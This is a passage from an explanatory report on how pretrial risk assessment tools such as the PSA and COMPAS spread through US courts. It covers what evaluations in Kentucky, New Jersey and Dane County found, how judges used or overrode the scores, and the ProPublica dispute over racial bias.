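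Support for the tools spread more widely than the warnings about them. Attorney General Eric Holder held a national symposium on pretrial justice in 2011, and a working group run by the bureau and the Institute began carrying out the symposium's recommendations that October. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Check Out the Recent Pretrial Justice Working Group 2013 Progress Report* describes more than 110 updates on this work, with guidance for legislators and philanthropists, among others. When a Colorado state commission recommended risk assessment, it cited Mamalian's publication. By then, at least four of the state's judicial districts were introducing a tool, according to the Colorado Department of Public Safety.

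On January 30, 2013, more than nine months before the Arnold Foundation announced the PSA, the chief justices of the states endorsed Pepin's paper. The Conference of Chief Justices' *Endorsing the Conference of State Court Administrators Policy Paper* urged court leaders to get evidence-based risk assessment adopted and to favor release conditions that didn't involve money. The National Institute of Corrections recommended Pepin's paper to anyone who wanted to reduce the need for pretrial jail beds.

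Pepin had reassured his readers that they were "joining in some very good and credible company" and named seven other organizations, including the police chiefs. But the police chiefs' 2011 resolution came out of a roundtable they held with the Pretrial Justice Institute and the Bureau of Justice Assistance, the two bodies behind the 2010 meeting. The court managers' association adapted its 2017 resolution from one that the chief justices and state court administrators had passed that August. So the number of endorsements overstates how many organizations had examined the evidence for themselves.

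The same statistic also kept reappearing. The police chiefs' 2014 resolution cites the Institute's estimate that only 10% of jurisdictions used a validated tool. The National Association for Court Management's *Supporting Federal Efforts to Promote Pretrial Risk Assessment* (2017) repeats it after a period of rapid adoption. By then the estimate was probably out of date, and it made it look as if few jurisdictions had taken up a practice that was becoming common.

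Foundations other than Arnold helped too. The Public Welfare Foundation supported the center that promoted pretrial reform among state courts, according to one of the center's briefs by Susan Keilitz, who worked there. The MacArthur Foundation launched its Safety and Justice Challenge in 2015 to help places rely less on jail. According to the National Center for State Courts, 194 jurisdictions applied for this help and 20 were chosen, though not all the applicants wanted a risk assessment tool.

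The Institute also graded the states. Courthouse News reported that New Jersey was the only one to get an A, after passing a law in 2014 that Republican Governor Chris Christie had pushed for.

The coalition reached Congress on July 20, 2017, when Senators Kamala Harris, a California Democrat whose 2009 book was called *Smart on Crime*, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, introduced the Pretrial Integrity and Safety Act. It offered states grants to replace money bail with individual risk assessments. In the joint press release republished by Vote Smart (2017), Paul argued that Americans should get equal treatment whatever money or connections they have. The ACLU (2017) called the bill a step toward fixing the injustices of money bail. NACDL's *Nation's Criminal Defense Bar Applauds Introduction of Bipartisan Pretrial Integrity and Safety* (2017) highlighted the guidelines favoring release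 and the early appointment of a lawyer.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, sponsored the House version, the *Pretrial Integrity and Safety Act of 2017* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2017). The bill put the annual cost of pretrial detention at $14 billion and would have set aside $15 million in grants for fiscal year 2018. Courts that took the money would have had to use locally validated tools and report every year on what they had done to keep them accurate and free of unwarranted disparities. They would also have had to aim for at least 95% of defendants returning to court, no more than 10% being rearrested before trial, and at least 85% being released.

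Of Pepin's two model systems, Kentucky met only the target for rearrests, by his figures, and Washington missed all three targets, with 88% making every appearance, 12% rearrested and 80% released, so the sponsors were asking ordinary counties to do better than the places that had inspired the movement.

The reporting duties would still have put a national condition on local use of the tools, at least for courts that wanted the grants. Talking Points Memo reported that Harris and Paul stressed in a joint op-ed that states would have to show their risk assessments were not discriminatory. The chief justices and state court administrators supported the bill in August. But ProPublica's *Pretrial Integrity and Safety Act of 2017* (2017), which tracks the Senate version, lists no action after the bill was referred to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. Counties kept adopting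 tools without the grants or the conditions.

### What the state comparison found

Wenzelburger and König tested these explanations against each other. They recorded whether each of the 50 states had a statewide pretrial tool in use in each year from 2000 to 2020, for a total of 1,050 state-years. They then used a panel logit, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes observed repeatedly over time, to estimate how the odds of having a tool change with one factor while the others stay fixed. They used the previous year's values for spending, debt and imprisonment so that a new tool couldn't influence the figures meant to explain it.

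| Explanation | Measure | Link with having a statewide tool |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal pressure | Police and corrections spending per resident | Positive |
| | Prisoners per resident | Positive |
| | Public debt per resident | Positive |
| Neighbors | Share of bordering states with a tool the year before | Positive |
| | Average distance to states with a tool | Negative: closer states were likelier to have one |
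| Party | Democratic governor | Positive |
| | Democratic share of state House seats | Positive |
| | Democratic share of state Senate seats | Not significant, except with regional controls |
| Crime | Violent crime per resident | Negative |
| Other | State liberalism, harsh sentencing laws, elected judges | No consistent link |

Neighboring states' use of tools had a much larger effect than party control. For a state with a 5% chance of having a tool and four neighbors without one, Wenzelburger and König's estimates imply that a tool in one neighboring state would raise the odds about eightfold, to a chance of roughly 31%. A Democratic governor would slightly more than double the odds, to a chance of about 11%. They also found that debt and criminal justice spending made more difference than party control.

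The party result complicates the story of a bipartisan movement. A Democratic governor mattered only when the party was also strong in the legislature. In the estimates for state Houses, the governor's effect shrinks as the Republican share of seats grows, and it reaches zero at about 56%. The study's explanation is that Republicans supported reform mainly to save money and found it harder to abandon the tough-on-crime position. A Republican governor could still lead reform, as Chris Christie did in New Jersey.

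Although higher jail costs were associated with adoption, states with more violent crime were less likely to have a tool, presumably because politicians there feared the blame if someone they had released committed a serious crime. The study found no consistent sign that elected judges welcomed the tools. Some scholars had expected them to, because a judge blamed for a bad release can point to the score.

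These results are only associations, and they have other limits. A state counts as having a tool in every year it uses one, so the results mix the decision to adopt a tool with the decision to keep it. The measure of state liberalism ends in 2011 and repeats that year's value afterwards, so it is a weak guide to the years when adoption was fastest. The study also excludes counties, many of which adopted tools before their states did. The main results still held with data starting in 1995, with controls for region, and without cases such as Nevada, where the tool had no basis in legislation.

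The neighbor effect is the hardest to interpret. Officials may have studied the results in a neighboring state and decided that the tool worked, or they may have copied the neighbor without checking. A foundation or professional association may also have approached both states. All three would produce the same pattern, and the study acknowledges that data at this level can't separate them. Its design also couldn't measure the influence of professional associations, where much of the promotion took place.

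Officials could more easily find out who used a tool than whether it helped. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Risk Assessment Landscape*, an interactive map, was designed to show policymakers which tools their neighbors used. Its description covers the choice of tool at each stage of a case but doesn't mention results.

### How a tool could arrive without a vote

Virginia and New Jersey passed laws before they adopted risk assessment tools. Virginia's legislature passed the Pretrial Services Act in 1995, the state tested a computerized tool until 2000, and statewide use began in 2003. By the time California's governor signed a risk assessment law in August 2018, at least six entire states and dozens of other jurisdictions had adopted pretrial risk assessment, according to the American Constitution Society (2018). California's voters overturned the law before it took effect.

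In other states, the courts acted first. Utah's Judicial Council, which sets policy for the state's courts, created a committee that studied practices elsewhere and made 12 recommendations in November 2015. Like Ohio, Utah then put a tool into statewide use before its legislature passed a law on it. Nevada started its rollout without legislation, and the state supreme court later made the tool mandatory. State court leaders saw court rules as an alternative to statutes. When they met at a summit to plan reforms, their teams listed "new legislation and/or court rules" among their priorities, according to Safety and Justice Challenge's *State Court Leaders Convene Summit to Reform Pretrial Practices*.

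Many counties could adopt a risk assessment tool without asking elected officials for a new law or a large new budget item. Judges could already lawfully consider the information behind a score, and the PSA was free. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research addresses its readiness guide to a jurisdiction's "criminal justice leaders," whom it expects to make the decision. Grodensky and colleagues found that, among the seven counties they studied, those with a pretrial services program were generally more likely to adopt the PSA. Those counties already had staff who could run it.

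The Joint Technology Committee (2016), which advises courts on their computer systems, similarly described automating a pretrial tool as "a relatively small project" with potentially large benefits. That is a fair description of the software, but the project also changed what judges saw before deciding whether someone went to jail. In most counties, no one had to hold a public hearing on that change.

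Reformers needed legislation to change bail law itself, for example to abolish money bail or allow preventive detention. New Jersey's law introduced risk assessment as part of a new bail system. A county that acted administratively could instead add the score to its existing system and keep its bail schedule and bondsmen, even though the coalition had promoted the tools as a replacement for both.

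Legislatures eventually took an interest. In 2017 alone, 14 states either passed laws that introduced or regulated pretrial assessments or ordered the development of a local tool. Pilots let officials start using a tool before legislators paid attention, and stop if legislators objected. Iowa was piloting the PSA with a view to statewide use when political opposition grew. The legislature called for an end to the pilot in a 2018 budget bill, after courts had begun using the scores, and the governor closed it at the end of the year. König and Wenzelburger (2021), in *When Politicization Stops Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, found that this kind of political conflict was central in three states that halted or heavily restricted their tools.

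## What studies found once the tools were in use

In the mid-2010s, counties adopting pretrial risk assessment tools could find plenty of research on whether the scores predicted missed court dates and new arrests, but very little on how jail populations changed once judges began to see the scores. Most outcome evaluations came out from 2018 onward, and few could show an effect attributable to the tool itself.

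### What adopters had to go on

Most of the early evidence came from validation studies. DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues (2020), with a grant from the Arnold Foundation, tested the PSA on more than 160,000 Kentucky cases and found its accuracy within the range the field generally accepts. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Pretrial Assessment Tools* cites that study and a retest of the federal courts' tool on more than 85,000 people. Local validation is still the most common kind of study. PRA's *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) tests how well the PSA predicts missed court dates and new arrests in one South Dakota county, with separate checks by race and gender.

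Supporters could also cite older research comparing formulas with people. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research points to a 1996 review of 136 studies from education, psychology and criminal justice, in which formulas on average predicted outcomes better than professionals using their own judgment. The outcomes included whether a student would pass a course and whether a parolee would follow the rules.

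In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues based a forecast on a simulation, using a machine-learning model trained on several hundred thousand New York City arrests. Like the PSA's developers, they could not know whether jailed defendants would have missed court. But New York cases reached judges more or less at random, and some judges released far more people than others. The researchers could therefore take the people whom lenient judges had released, use the model to pick which of them to jail next until the jailing rate matched a stricter judge's, and compare the model's choices with that judge's.

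"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" estimated that following its model could cut crime by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime. Crime here mainly meant missing court, the only risk that New York law let judges weigh. In the invented county from the first section, judges release 700 people and 175 of them miss court. A 24.7% cut would reduce that to about 132.

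That number holds only if every judge follows the ranking. Real courts show the judge a score and let the judge decide, and most use something much cruder than Kleinberg's model, such as the PSA's table of points. The simulation is good evidence that judges could have made better decisions, but it doesn't show whether they would do so if given a score. Kentucky was an early and very large test of that.

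### Kentucky's two reforms

House Bill 463, Kentucky's money-saving 2011 rewrite of its criminal law, required judges to consider a risk score when they set bail. It also required them to presume release without money bail for defendants rated low or moderate risk, about 90% of the total. Judges could override that presumption. A pretrial officer presented each case, usually by phone and within 24 hours of booking, and the judge decided in a few minutes.

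Megan Stevenson, a law professor, followed more than a million Kentucky cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). She found a sudden change in bail decisions just after the law took effect, which is hard to attribute to anything else because the rules changed for the whole state at once. Judges required money bail less often, but the share of defendants released from jail rose only slightly, and missed court dates and new arrests also rose slightly. Judges then went back to their old habits, and The Appeal's *New Data Suggests Risk Assessment Tools Have Little Impact on Pretrial Incarceration* reports that release rates returned to their pre-2011 levels over about three years. Overall, judges followed the recommendation to release without bail in only 29% of the cases Stevenson examined.

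Kentucky replaced its own tool with the PSA in July 2013, while those gains were fading. The switch changed little, although the Arnold Foundation reported promising early results. In a brief for the American Constitution Society, Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac concluded that the effects of these tools depend "crucially on how judges use them."

From 2013 to 2017, Kentucky also phased in Administrative Release, a program that took judges out of some release decisions. It automatically released people on their own recognizance if they had low risk scores and faced certain non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanor charges, such as shoplifting. Everyone else went to a judge as before. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, compared eligible and ineligible defendants in the same county before and after the program began. The comparison is valid if the two groups' outcomes would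 have followed parallel trends without the program.

This time, release on recognizance rose by 50 percentage points among eligible people, more than tripling. They spent over 40% fewer hours in jail, or about 223,000 fewer hours a year, even though 76% of such people had already been getting out within a day. The share who missed court rose by 3.3 percentage points. New arrests rose by 0.7 points, a change small enough to be due to chance. Albright calculates that the change avoided 26 days of jail for each additional missed court appearance, which implies roughly 360 extra missed appearances a year across the state.

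The trade-off was harsher for people who would otherwise have had to pay bail. Of this group, 47% got out within a day but would not have under money bail. However, 12% of those who would have attended court missed it, and 4.6% of those who would have avoided a new arrest were arrested again. That is about one new arrest for every ten people released sooner, although whether the arrest figure is statistically significant depends on the method.

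Both reforms used a risk score to sort defendants. Under House Bill 463, an official had to persuade a judge by phone in each case to act on the score. Under Administrative Release, a rule based on a fairly simple score applied automatically. The automatic rule changed far more than the advisory score did, but the whole gap can't be attributed to judges' discretion, because Administrative Release covered only minor charges.

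### Why New Jersey can't settle the question

New Jersey is the example supporters cite most, and it had the biggest results. Its reform, which took effect on January 1, 2017, almost eliminated money bail, introduced the PSA with a decision framework, allowed judges to detain people without bail, created a program to monitor people on release, and set deadlines for hearings and trials. Anderson, Redcross and colleagues studied the first year for MDRC, a nonprofit research organization, in *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* (2019), which Arnold Ventures funded.

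The reform applied to the whole state, so there was no unaffected group to compare with. The researchers instead used an interrupted time series. They projected the trend in monthly figures from January 2009 to June 2016 into 2017, and treated the difference between the projected and actual figures as the effect of the reform. They left out the second half of 2016 because pilots and training had already begun to change practice. The data covered about 1.78 million arrests.

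The researchers first noticed that New Jersey's police were making fewer arrests than projected, 15,264 instead of 17,444 in July 2017. Almost all of the drop was in minor charges, so the cases that reached the courts were more serious on average than before. Newark's police were also cutting back on stop-and-frisk around that time under a federal agreement, but the pattern was much the same without Newark's county. For a cleaner comparison, the researchers concentrated on indictable charges, New Jersey's equivalent of felonies, whose number had barely changed.

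| People arrested on indictable charges | Projected without the reform | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Charged by warrant (July 2017) | 51.3% | 43.3% |
| Booked into jail at all (July 2017) | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| In jail for 10 days or more (July 2017) | 20.6% | 13.0% |
| In jail for 30 days or more (July 2017) | 13.1% | 8.5% |
| Still detained after the final release decision (January–October 2017) | 21.9% | 7.3% |

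Slightly more people went to jail at first, because anyone charged by warrant now had to wait there for a hearing and could no longer pay bail at the police station. But they were released much sooner. All but one of the 21 counties detained significantly fewer people than projected.

A county that wanted only the PSA could learn little from these results, because the reform also changed hearings and bail rules. Before the reform, the first hearing took place 5.7 days after booking on average and did little more than put the charges on record. Afterwards, the average wait was 1.2 days, a public defender was present, and the judge decided on release. Judges set money bail as an initial condition only three times in 2017, and they could detain someone only if the prosecutor asked. Those rules would probably have reduced detention considerably even without a risk score. Most people released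 without conditions never saw a judge first, because the police had given them a summons and a court date.

The clearest evidence of the score's effect comes from the police station, where officers use it to help decide between a warrant and a summons. In early 2017 the attorney general's guidelines allowed a warrant at a score of 4 or more. In May the threshold dropped to 3. Over the second half of the year the share of warrants rose back toward its old level, and Anderson and colleagues think the new threshold may be the reason. The formula had not changed, so if they are right, officials undid part of the score's effect just by lowering the threshold.

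The headline figures for New Jersey also include years before its pretrial reform took effect. MDRC's *Study Finds New Jersey's Pretrial Reform Shows Early Signs*, a press release that lists an Arnold Ventures contact, cites a 43.9% fall in the pretrial jail population from January 2015 to January 2018, but the law was in force for only the last of those three years. ACLU of New Jersey (2019) reported 6,000 fewer people in jail before trial in October 2018 than six years earlier, and most of that period also came before the reform. Officials were preparing for the law during some of that time, so it may have caused part of the earlier fall, but the risk scores could not have, because judges hadn't yet seen them.

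According to the ACLU of New Jersey's account of the courts' report, the state's rates of new criminal activity and missed court dates were not meaningfully different from those under money bail. The jail population fell in every demographic group, but racial disparities remained. Cindy Redcross, the MDRC study's lead author, said in the press release that courts were carrying out such reforms with "little guidance from empirical evidence."

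Smaller places show the same pattern, and the tool's effect is also hard to isolate there. Mecklenburg County, one of the Arnold Foundation's two success stories in 2015, released more people with no increase in missed court dates or new charges, according to a summary of the evaluation by MDRC (2019). But the county had switched to the PSA from another risk tool, and Redcross, Henderson and colleagues (2019) say they studied the effects of "PSA-related policy changes." Yakima County, Washington, released 73% of defendants after adopting the PSA and other improvements, up from 53%, with no significant change in court attendance or arrests. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, which reports the Yakima figures, acknowledges that studies have largely been unable to separate the tools' effects from those of the reforms around them.

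It names one exception, a Virginia experiment that the Arnold Foundation helped to fund. Judges randomly assigned to training on a decision framework were twice as likely to release people as judges without the training. Virginia's courts already had the state's risk scores, so the result supports the framework more than the scores.

### One change at a time in Dane County

Dane County's randomized trial varied only whether the commissioner and both lawyers saw the PSA report. Besides the null results described in the first section, Danser and colleagues found no significant difference in their measures of racial fairness.

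In Dane County, the PSA report shifted cash bail from low-scoring defendants toward high-scoring ones, an effect the reform coalition had not advertised. Among defendants with a new-arrest score of 5, commissioners gave a signature bond to 58% without the report and 45% with it. The share given bail of $500 or less rose from 19% to 30%, while the share given higher bail hardly changed. Low scorers had to pay cash less often with the report.

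Danser and colleagues offer two guesses about why none of this affected outcomes. One is that the PSA didn't sort people well by risk in Dane County. The rate of missed court dates rose only modestly from the lowest scores to the highest. This relationship was weaker than in Oregon and New Mexico, though it was measured only among people who spent at least a day out of jail and might have been stronger if everyone had been released.

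The other guess, that the type of bail rarely changes what people do, is a bigger problem for risk assessment tools in general. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would behave well under cash bail and badly under a signature bond, while the rest would behave the same either way. For every 1,000 people with a new-arrest score of 5, seeing the report leads commissioners to withhold signature bonds from about 130. If 5% of those 130 respond, the report changes the behavior of six or seven people, an effect that would be hard to detect in a one-county trial. Albright's Kentucky results fit this fairly well, since 88% of the people who would have come to court under money bail came without it.

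If the second guess is right, a more accurate score wouldn't help much in a court that uses it to set bail. The gain would come from releasing more people, because bail was doing little to control their behavior.

In a county memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) told officials that staff would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from January 3, 2020, four years before the final results came. Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* reports those results, including the finding that the tool had "failed to achieve hoped-for improvements." By then the council had been on hiatus for more than a year for lack of staff, and its pretrial subcommittee could not meet. According to WisPolitics' *Dane County selected for strategic pretrial planning project*, the county has since joined a planning project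 that will set performance metrics and look for research partners.

It would be unfair to single out Dane County for this. It ran the trial, and hardly anyone else did.

### What judges did with the scores

Judges outside Kentucky also departed from recommendations. In Harris County, Texas, a federal judge found that local judges had departed from the pretrial department's release recommendations as much as 66% of the time, as the law professors Brandon Garrett and John Monahan recount in *Judging Risk*.

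In *Pretrial risk assessment instruments in practice*, Copp, Blomberg and colleagues (2022) studied a large county in the southeastern United States. They found little evidence that people spent less time in jail after the county adopted its tool, or that judges released more of them without financial conditions. The main reason was that judges often replaced the tool's recommendation with something harsher, frequently a financial condition, and particularly for Black and Latino defendants. These departures were also associated with more missed court dates and arrests. Judges may depart in cases that are riskier in ways the score misses, so the departures may not have caused those outcomes, but the finding gives little support for trusting judges' instincts over the tool.

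Researchers disagree about whether risk assessment tools widened racial gaps in Kentucky. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention once she allowed for trends that differed by region. According to the summary in Pruss's *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), an earlier study by Albright found that disparities grew because judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. Much of the disagreement may come from how the studies treated differences between counties.

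Judges' own accounts are more favorable. In a 2019 national survey, 63% said they always or often agreed with the scores, and 79% said their decisions were always or often consistent with them. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) cites these figures in a review of earlier research, then reports interviews with 27 judges in four big-city courts, 44% of all the judges there who handled pretrial hearings. The judges used the scores selectively, tending to bring up a score when it supported a restrictive decision. Esthappan argues that the scores helped them justify such decisions while they were short of time, legally bound to impose the least restrictive conditions, and exposed to public criticism. He also cites work showing that judges became more likely to override scores with harsher decisions after a shocking local event, such as the arrest of a released defendant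 for a violent crime.

In these courts, a judge could ignore a score that supported release and cite one that supported jail, and the record would show that the judge had consulted the score both times. This complicates the worry that judges would simply defer to the tools.

*Pretrial Decision-Making Matrices* (Lowder, Kamara and Kent, 2023) examines the decision frameworks of 29 Indiana counties that used the same risk assessment tool. The tables in these frameworks gave more weight to the current charge than to the risk score. Allowing for how often judges typically follow recommendations, the paper estimates that the score explains between 20% and 36% of the variation in decisions. A county could therefore have a valid tool and judges who follow recommendations, and still base most of its decisions on other factors.

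In the extreme case, Pruss found that judges in Pennsylvania overwhelmingly ignored a risk tool built for sentencing. A 2010 law ordered the state's sentencing commission to build the tool, and the commission introduced it in July 2020. It adds up points for age, prior convictions and other facts to give a score between 0 and 18. For people with low or high scores, it suggests that the judge seek more information, usually a report by a probation officer. Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other officials, and the judges described the tool with words such as "useless" and "boring."

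Even judges who favored risk assessment had no use for this version of the tool, so distrust of algorithms doesn't explain their indifference well. Pruss gives three other reasons. Counties already had their own customs about when to order a report. The commission had responded to years of criticism by stripping the tool down until judges saw only a small box reading "Additional Information" or "NA." And information about the tool was not reaching judges well. Pruss approached 86 judges and spoke to 15, who were probably more interested in the subject than most, which makes their indifference more telling. The commission's own early analysis found no effect on sentences. Pruss adds that the tool may still have created extra work for probation staff and lengthened waits in jail before trial.

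Judges sometimes help defendants by overriding a risk score. Virginia's sentencing tool counts youth as a risk factor and would have lengthened young people's sentences, but judges reduced that effect by departing from it. The same judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score.

### What counties didn't measure

About two-thirds of the jurisdictions studied for Mapping Pretrial Injustice did not track how their risk assessment tool had affected their jail population, The Appeal reports. Researchers for the project interviewed officials at 38 pretrial agencies in depth and at 18 others by email. Nine jurisdictions said the number of people in jail before trial had fallen since adoption. None reported a link between the tool and smaller racial disparities, and only a few were trying to measure disparities.

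This is better evidence that nobody was checking than that the tools don't work, though the project's critics of risk assessment took it as the latter. The Appeal mentions two counties where jail numbers rose after adoption. Spokane County, Washington, expanded its use of risk tools in January 2017 with a $1.75 million grant from the MacArthur Foundation, and nearly three years later its jail population was still above the 2016 level. Fresno County, California, adopted Virginia's tool in 2012, and the number of people in jail before trial rose from around 1,600 to more than 2,000 in two years. These are simple before-and-after counts, like the fall in Mecklenburg County that the Arnold Foundation had advertised, and arrests, court delays or a change in state law could have moved any of them.

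Counties could have monitored these tools better without running a randomized trial. Kentucky's judges returned to their old habits over about three years, and a monthly count of how often they followed the recommendation would have revealed this while officials could still respond. The count requires only the score, the recommendation and the judge's decision, which any court using the tool already has. But collecting them in one place takes work, and neither the PSA's license nor most of the endorsements that promoted such tools required anyone to do it.

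The research was also slow. When the Arnold Foundation opened the PSA to every jurisdiction in July 2018, MDRC had not yet published its findings on Mecklenburg County or New Jersey, and the Dane County trial was still enrolling cases.

### Better than judges, or beside the point?

Supporters can make a respectable case from these findings. *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2021) responds to fears that the tools were increasing detention and racial disparities. (Desmarais works for Policy Research Associates, the firm that did the Pennington County validation.) The scores predict outcomes, usually moderately well, and formulas have a long record of outperforming unaided judgment. Places that combined a tool with other reforms, such as New Jersey and Yakima County, released many more people without a noticeable rise in crime or missed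 court dates. The one trial able to measure a tool's effect found none, but it also found no measurable harm.

Neither the randomized evidence from Dane County nor Stevenson's study of Kentucky supports the strongest objection to the tools at the time, which was that they would make detention worse, above all for Black defendants. ProPublica's 2016 audit of COMPAS had made that fear famous, and some groups were calling for an end to the tools.

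The claim that a tool is harmless when ignored is weaker than it looks, though, because judges seldom ignore scores evenly across groups. Suppose a county has 100 Black and 100 white defendants with low scores, and judges release 40 of each group without money bail. The county adopts a tool that recommends release for all 200, and judges follow it for another 30 white defendants and another 10 Black ones. Nobody is worse off and 40 more people are at home, but a racial gap of 20 percentage points has opened where there was none, and officials can now say that the process is objective. Copp and colleagues' findings suggest that something like this happens in at least one place, and Dane County's trial suggests that it doesn't have to.

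A review by Lowder and colleagues found fairly consistent signs that the tools lead judges to use less money bail, though the effects vary a lot in size and in how long they last. Some studies found no effect on safety, and others found small increases in nonviolent rearrests. A small increase is expected when more people are released, and many reformers would accept it. But the coalition had told sheriffs and police chiefs that a county could reduce both its jail population and crime, as in Kleinberg's simulation. No court has yet shown that using a score does this in practice.

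Most of the disagreement is over what to compare the tool with. A score predicts better than an unaided judge, and it costs little if the county already has the records. But it looks poor next to other reforms. Automatic release for minor charges, an early hearing with a lawyer, and an end to money bail all have larger measured effects than showing a judge a score. Some of those policies also use scores, as Kentucky's automatic release did, but as part of a rule that someone had to be willing to adopt.

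Randomized studies of the PSA in other jurisdictions may provide better evidence on the tool alone. Danser and colleagues' group at Harvard Law School has been running these studies and plans to use them to test whether weak sorting and undeterred defendants explain the result in Dane County.

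## How courts, journalists and legislatures began to oversee the tools

Attorney General Eric Holder, one of the first senior officials to question risk scores in public, had helped to spread them. In 2011 he hosted a symposium on pretrial justice that led the Bureau of Justice Assistance to promote the scores for years. In July 2014, a year after Kentucky's judges began using the PSA, his department asked for a federal study of risk assessment. It was mainly worried about the use of risk scores in sentencing, where several states had begun to use them.

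### Holder's request for a study

Each year the Justice Department must write to the US Sentencing Commission, an independent agency in the judicial branch that issues guidelines for federal judges. The U.S. Department of Justice (2017) released its letter of July 29, 2014, among other papers, to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which had obtained Wisconsin's COMPAS contract. The letter's discussion of data is mostly enthusiastic. Like Pepin's policy paper for the state courts, it uses *Moneyball* as its model, and it mentions without criticism that judges in every Kentucky county were using the Arnold Foundation's tool.

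The department objected specifically to using the tools to decide how long a convicted person stays in prison. It argued that the scores draw on facts such as education, employment and family circumstances, when a sentence should depend mainly on the crime. It expected sentences based on the scores to fall hardest on people from poor communities. It also thought that basing prison terms on predictions would make punishment less certain and so weaken deterrence. The department asked the Commission to study the tools and then issue a policy statement on their proper role.

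Three days later, Holder (2014), in *Attorney General Eric Holder Speaks at the National Association of Criminal Defense*, warned the defense lawyers' annual meeting that scores at sentencing might worsen "unwarranted and unjust disparities." He praised the use of risk assessment in parole and did not mention bail. Part of his argument would not have applied to the PSA, which leaves out education and work. But he also said that a sentence should not rest on a crime that has not happened, and a judge who jails a defendant before trial because of a high new-arrest score is relying on such a crime. Under *Salerno*, the law treats sentencing and pretrial detention differently.

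The Commission did not have to do what the department asked, but at first it agreed. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Final Priorities for Amendment Cycle* (2014), published that August, included a plan to study risk assessment tools and possibly to recommend how courts should use them. The plan was one sentence in an item about a larger study of reoffending. A federal judge who wrote the blog Hercules and the umpire disagreed with Holder in a post titled "Like the ostrich that buries its head in the sand."

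The larger study, *Recidivism Among Federal Offenders*, by Hunt and Dumville (2016) of the Commission's staff, appeared in March 2016, but the study of risk tools did not. By July 2015 the U.S. Department of Justice (2015) was asking the Commission to spend most of the coming year on a blueprint for restructuring federal sentencing. In its *Final Priorities for Amendment Cycle*, the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2016) kept the research on reoffending but no longer mentioned risk tools.

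EPIC asked for the missing report and then sued for it. In December 2017, it announced that the Justice Department had conceded that the Commission never produced one (EPIC, 2017). With its last batch of records in the case, the department released 359 pages with deletions and withheld another 2,367 in full. Holder had left office in 2015, and his request had set no deadline and required nobody to reply.

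### ProPublica's audit of COMPAS

ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, cited the missing study as a reason for doing its own. Its article *Machine Bias*, published in May 2016, examined COMPAS in Broward County, Florida. The sheriff's office there had begun using the scores in 2008, at a cost of about $22,000 a year, instead of building another jail. Staff scored nearly everyone soon after booking and gave the results to the judges who decided whom to release.

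Researchers at Florida State University had checked the county's scores in 2010 and called their accuracy "equivalent" across races, but they did not check whether COMPAS made different kinds of mistakes about different groups. Neither did Northpointe in its own 2009 validation study, nor New York, which began a pilot with probationers in 2001 and published its first full evaluation in 2012. Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh reviewed 19 American risk tools in 2013 and found that most had only one or two validation studies, often by the people who had built the tool.

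ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters used Florida's open-records laws to get the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, and kept those from the pretrial stage. They matched the scores by name and date of birth to about 80,000 criminal records and found errors in 3.75% of a sample of 400 matches. The main comparison covered the 7,214 people they could follow for two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters counted any score above 4 as "higher risk" because, according to Northpointe's guide, medium and high scores draw more interest from supervisors.

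Its published counts give these results for the two largest groups:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People followed for two years | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share arrested again | 51% | 39% |
| Share labeled higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| Of those not arrested again, share labeled higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Of those arrested again, share labeled low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Of those labeled higher risk, share arrested again | 63% | 59% |

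ProPublica emphasized the fourth and fifth rows. Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher risk. Among those who were, white defendants had more often been rated low risk. In a regression that controlled for prior crimes, later arrests, age and gender, Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score.

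Northpointe, later renamed equivant, rejected the charge of bias. Its *Response to ProPublica* claimed to demonstrate "accuracy equity and predictive parity." Accuracy equity means that the scores rank people equally well in each group. ProPublica's own figures support that, since COMPAS ranked about 62% of pairs correctly among both Black and white defendants. Predictive parity means that a label carries about the same chance of rearrest whatever the person's race, as the last row of the table shows. Northpointe also complained that one of ProPublica's models included people with less than two years of follow-up. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that this model accounts for time, so it could include them.

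Both sides could be right because they measured different things. Suppose police rearrest 60% of the people a tool labels higher risk and 30% of those it labels low risk, regardless of race. If the tool labels 50 of 100 Black defendants higher risk, police rearrest 30 of them and 15 of the other 50. That leaves 55 people who are not rearrested, and 20 of them, or 36%, were labeled higher risk. If the tool labels 20 of 100 white defendants higher risk, police rearrest 12 of them and 24 of the other 80. That leaves 64 people who are not rearrested, and 8 of them, or 12.5%, were labeled higher risk. The label predicts rearrest equally well for both groups, which was Northpointe's defense. But among people who are not rearrested, Black defendants are almost three times as likely to have been labeled higher risk, which is the kind of disparity ProPublica reported. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair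 Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a general version of this conflict, which disappears only if the groups have equal rearrest rates or the tool predicts perfectly.

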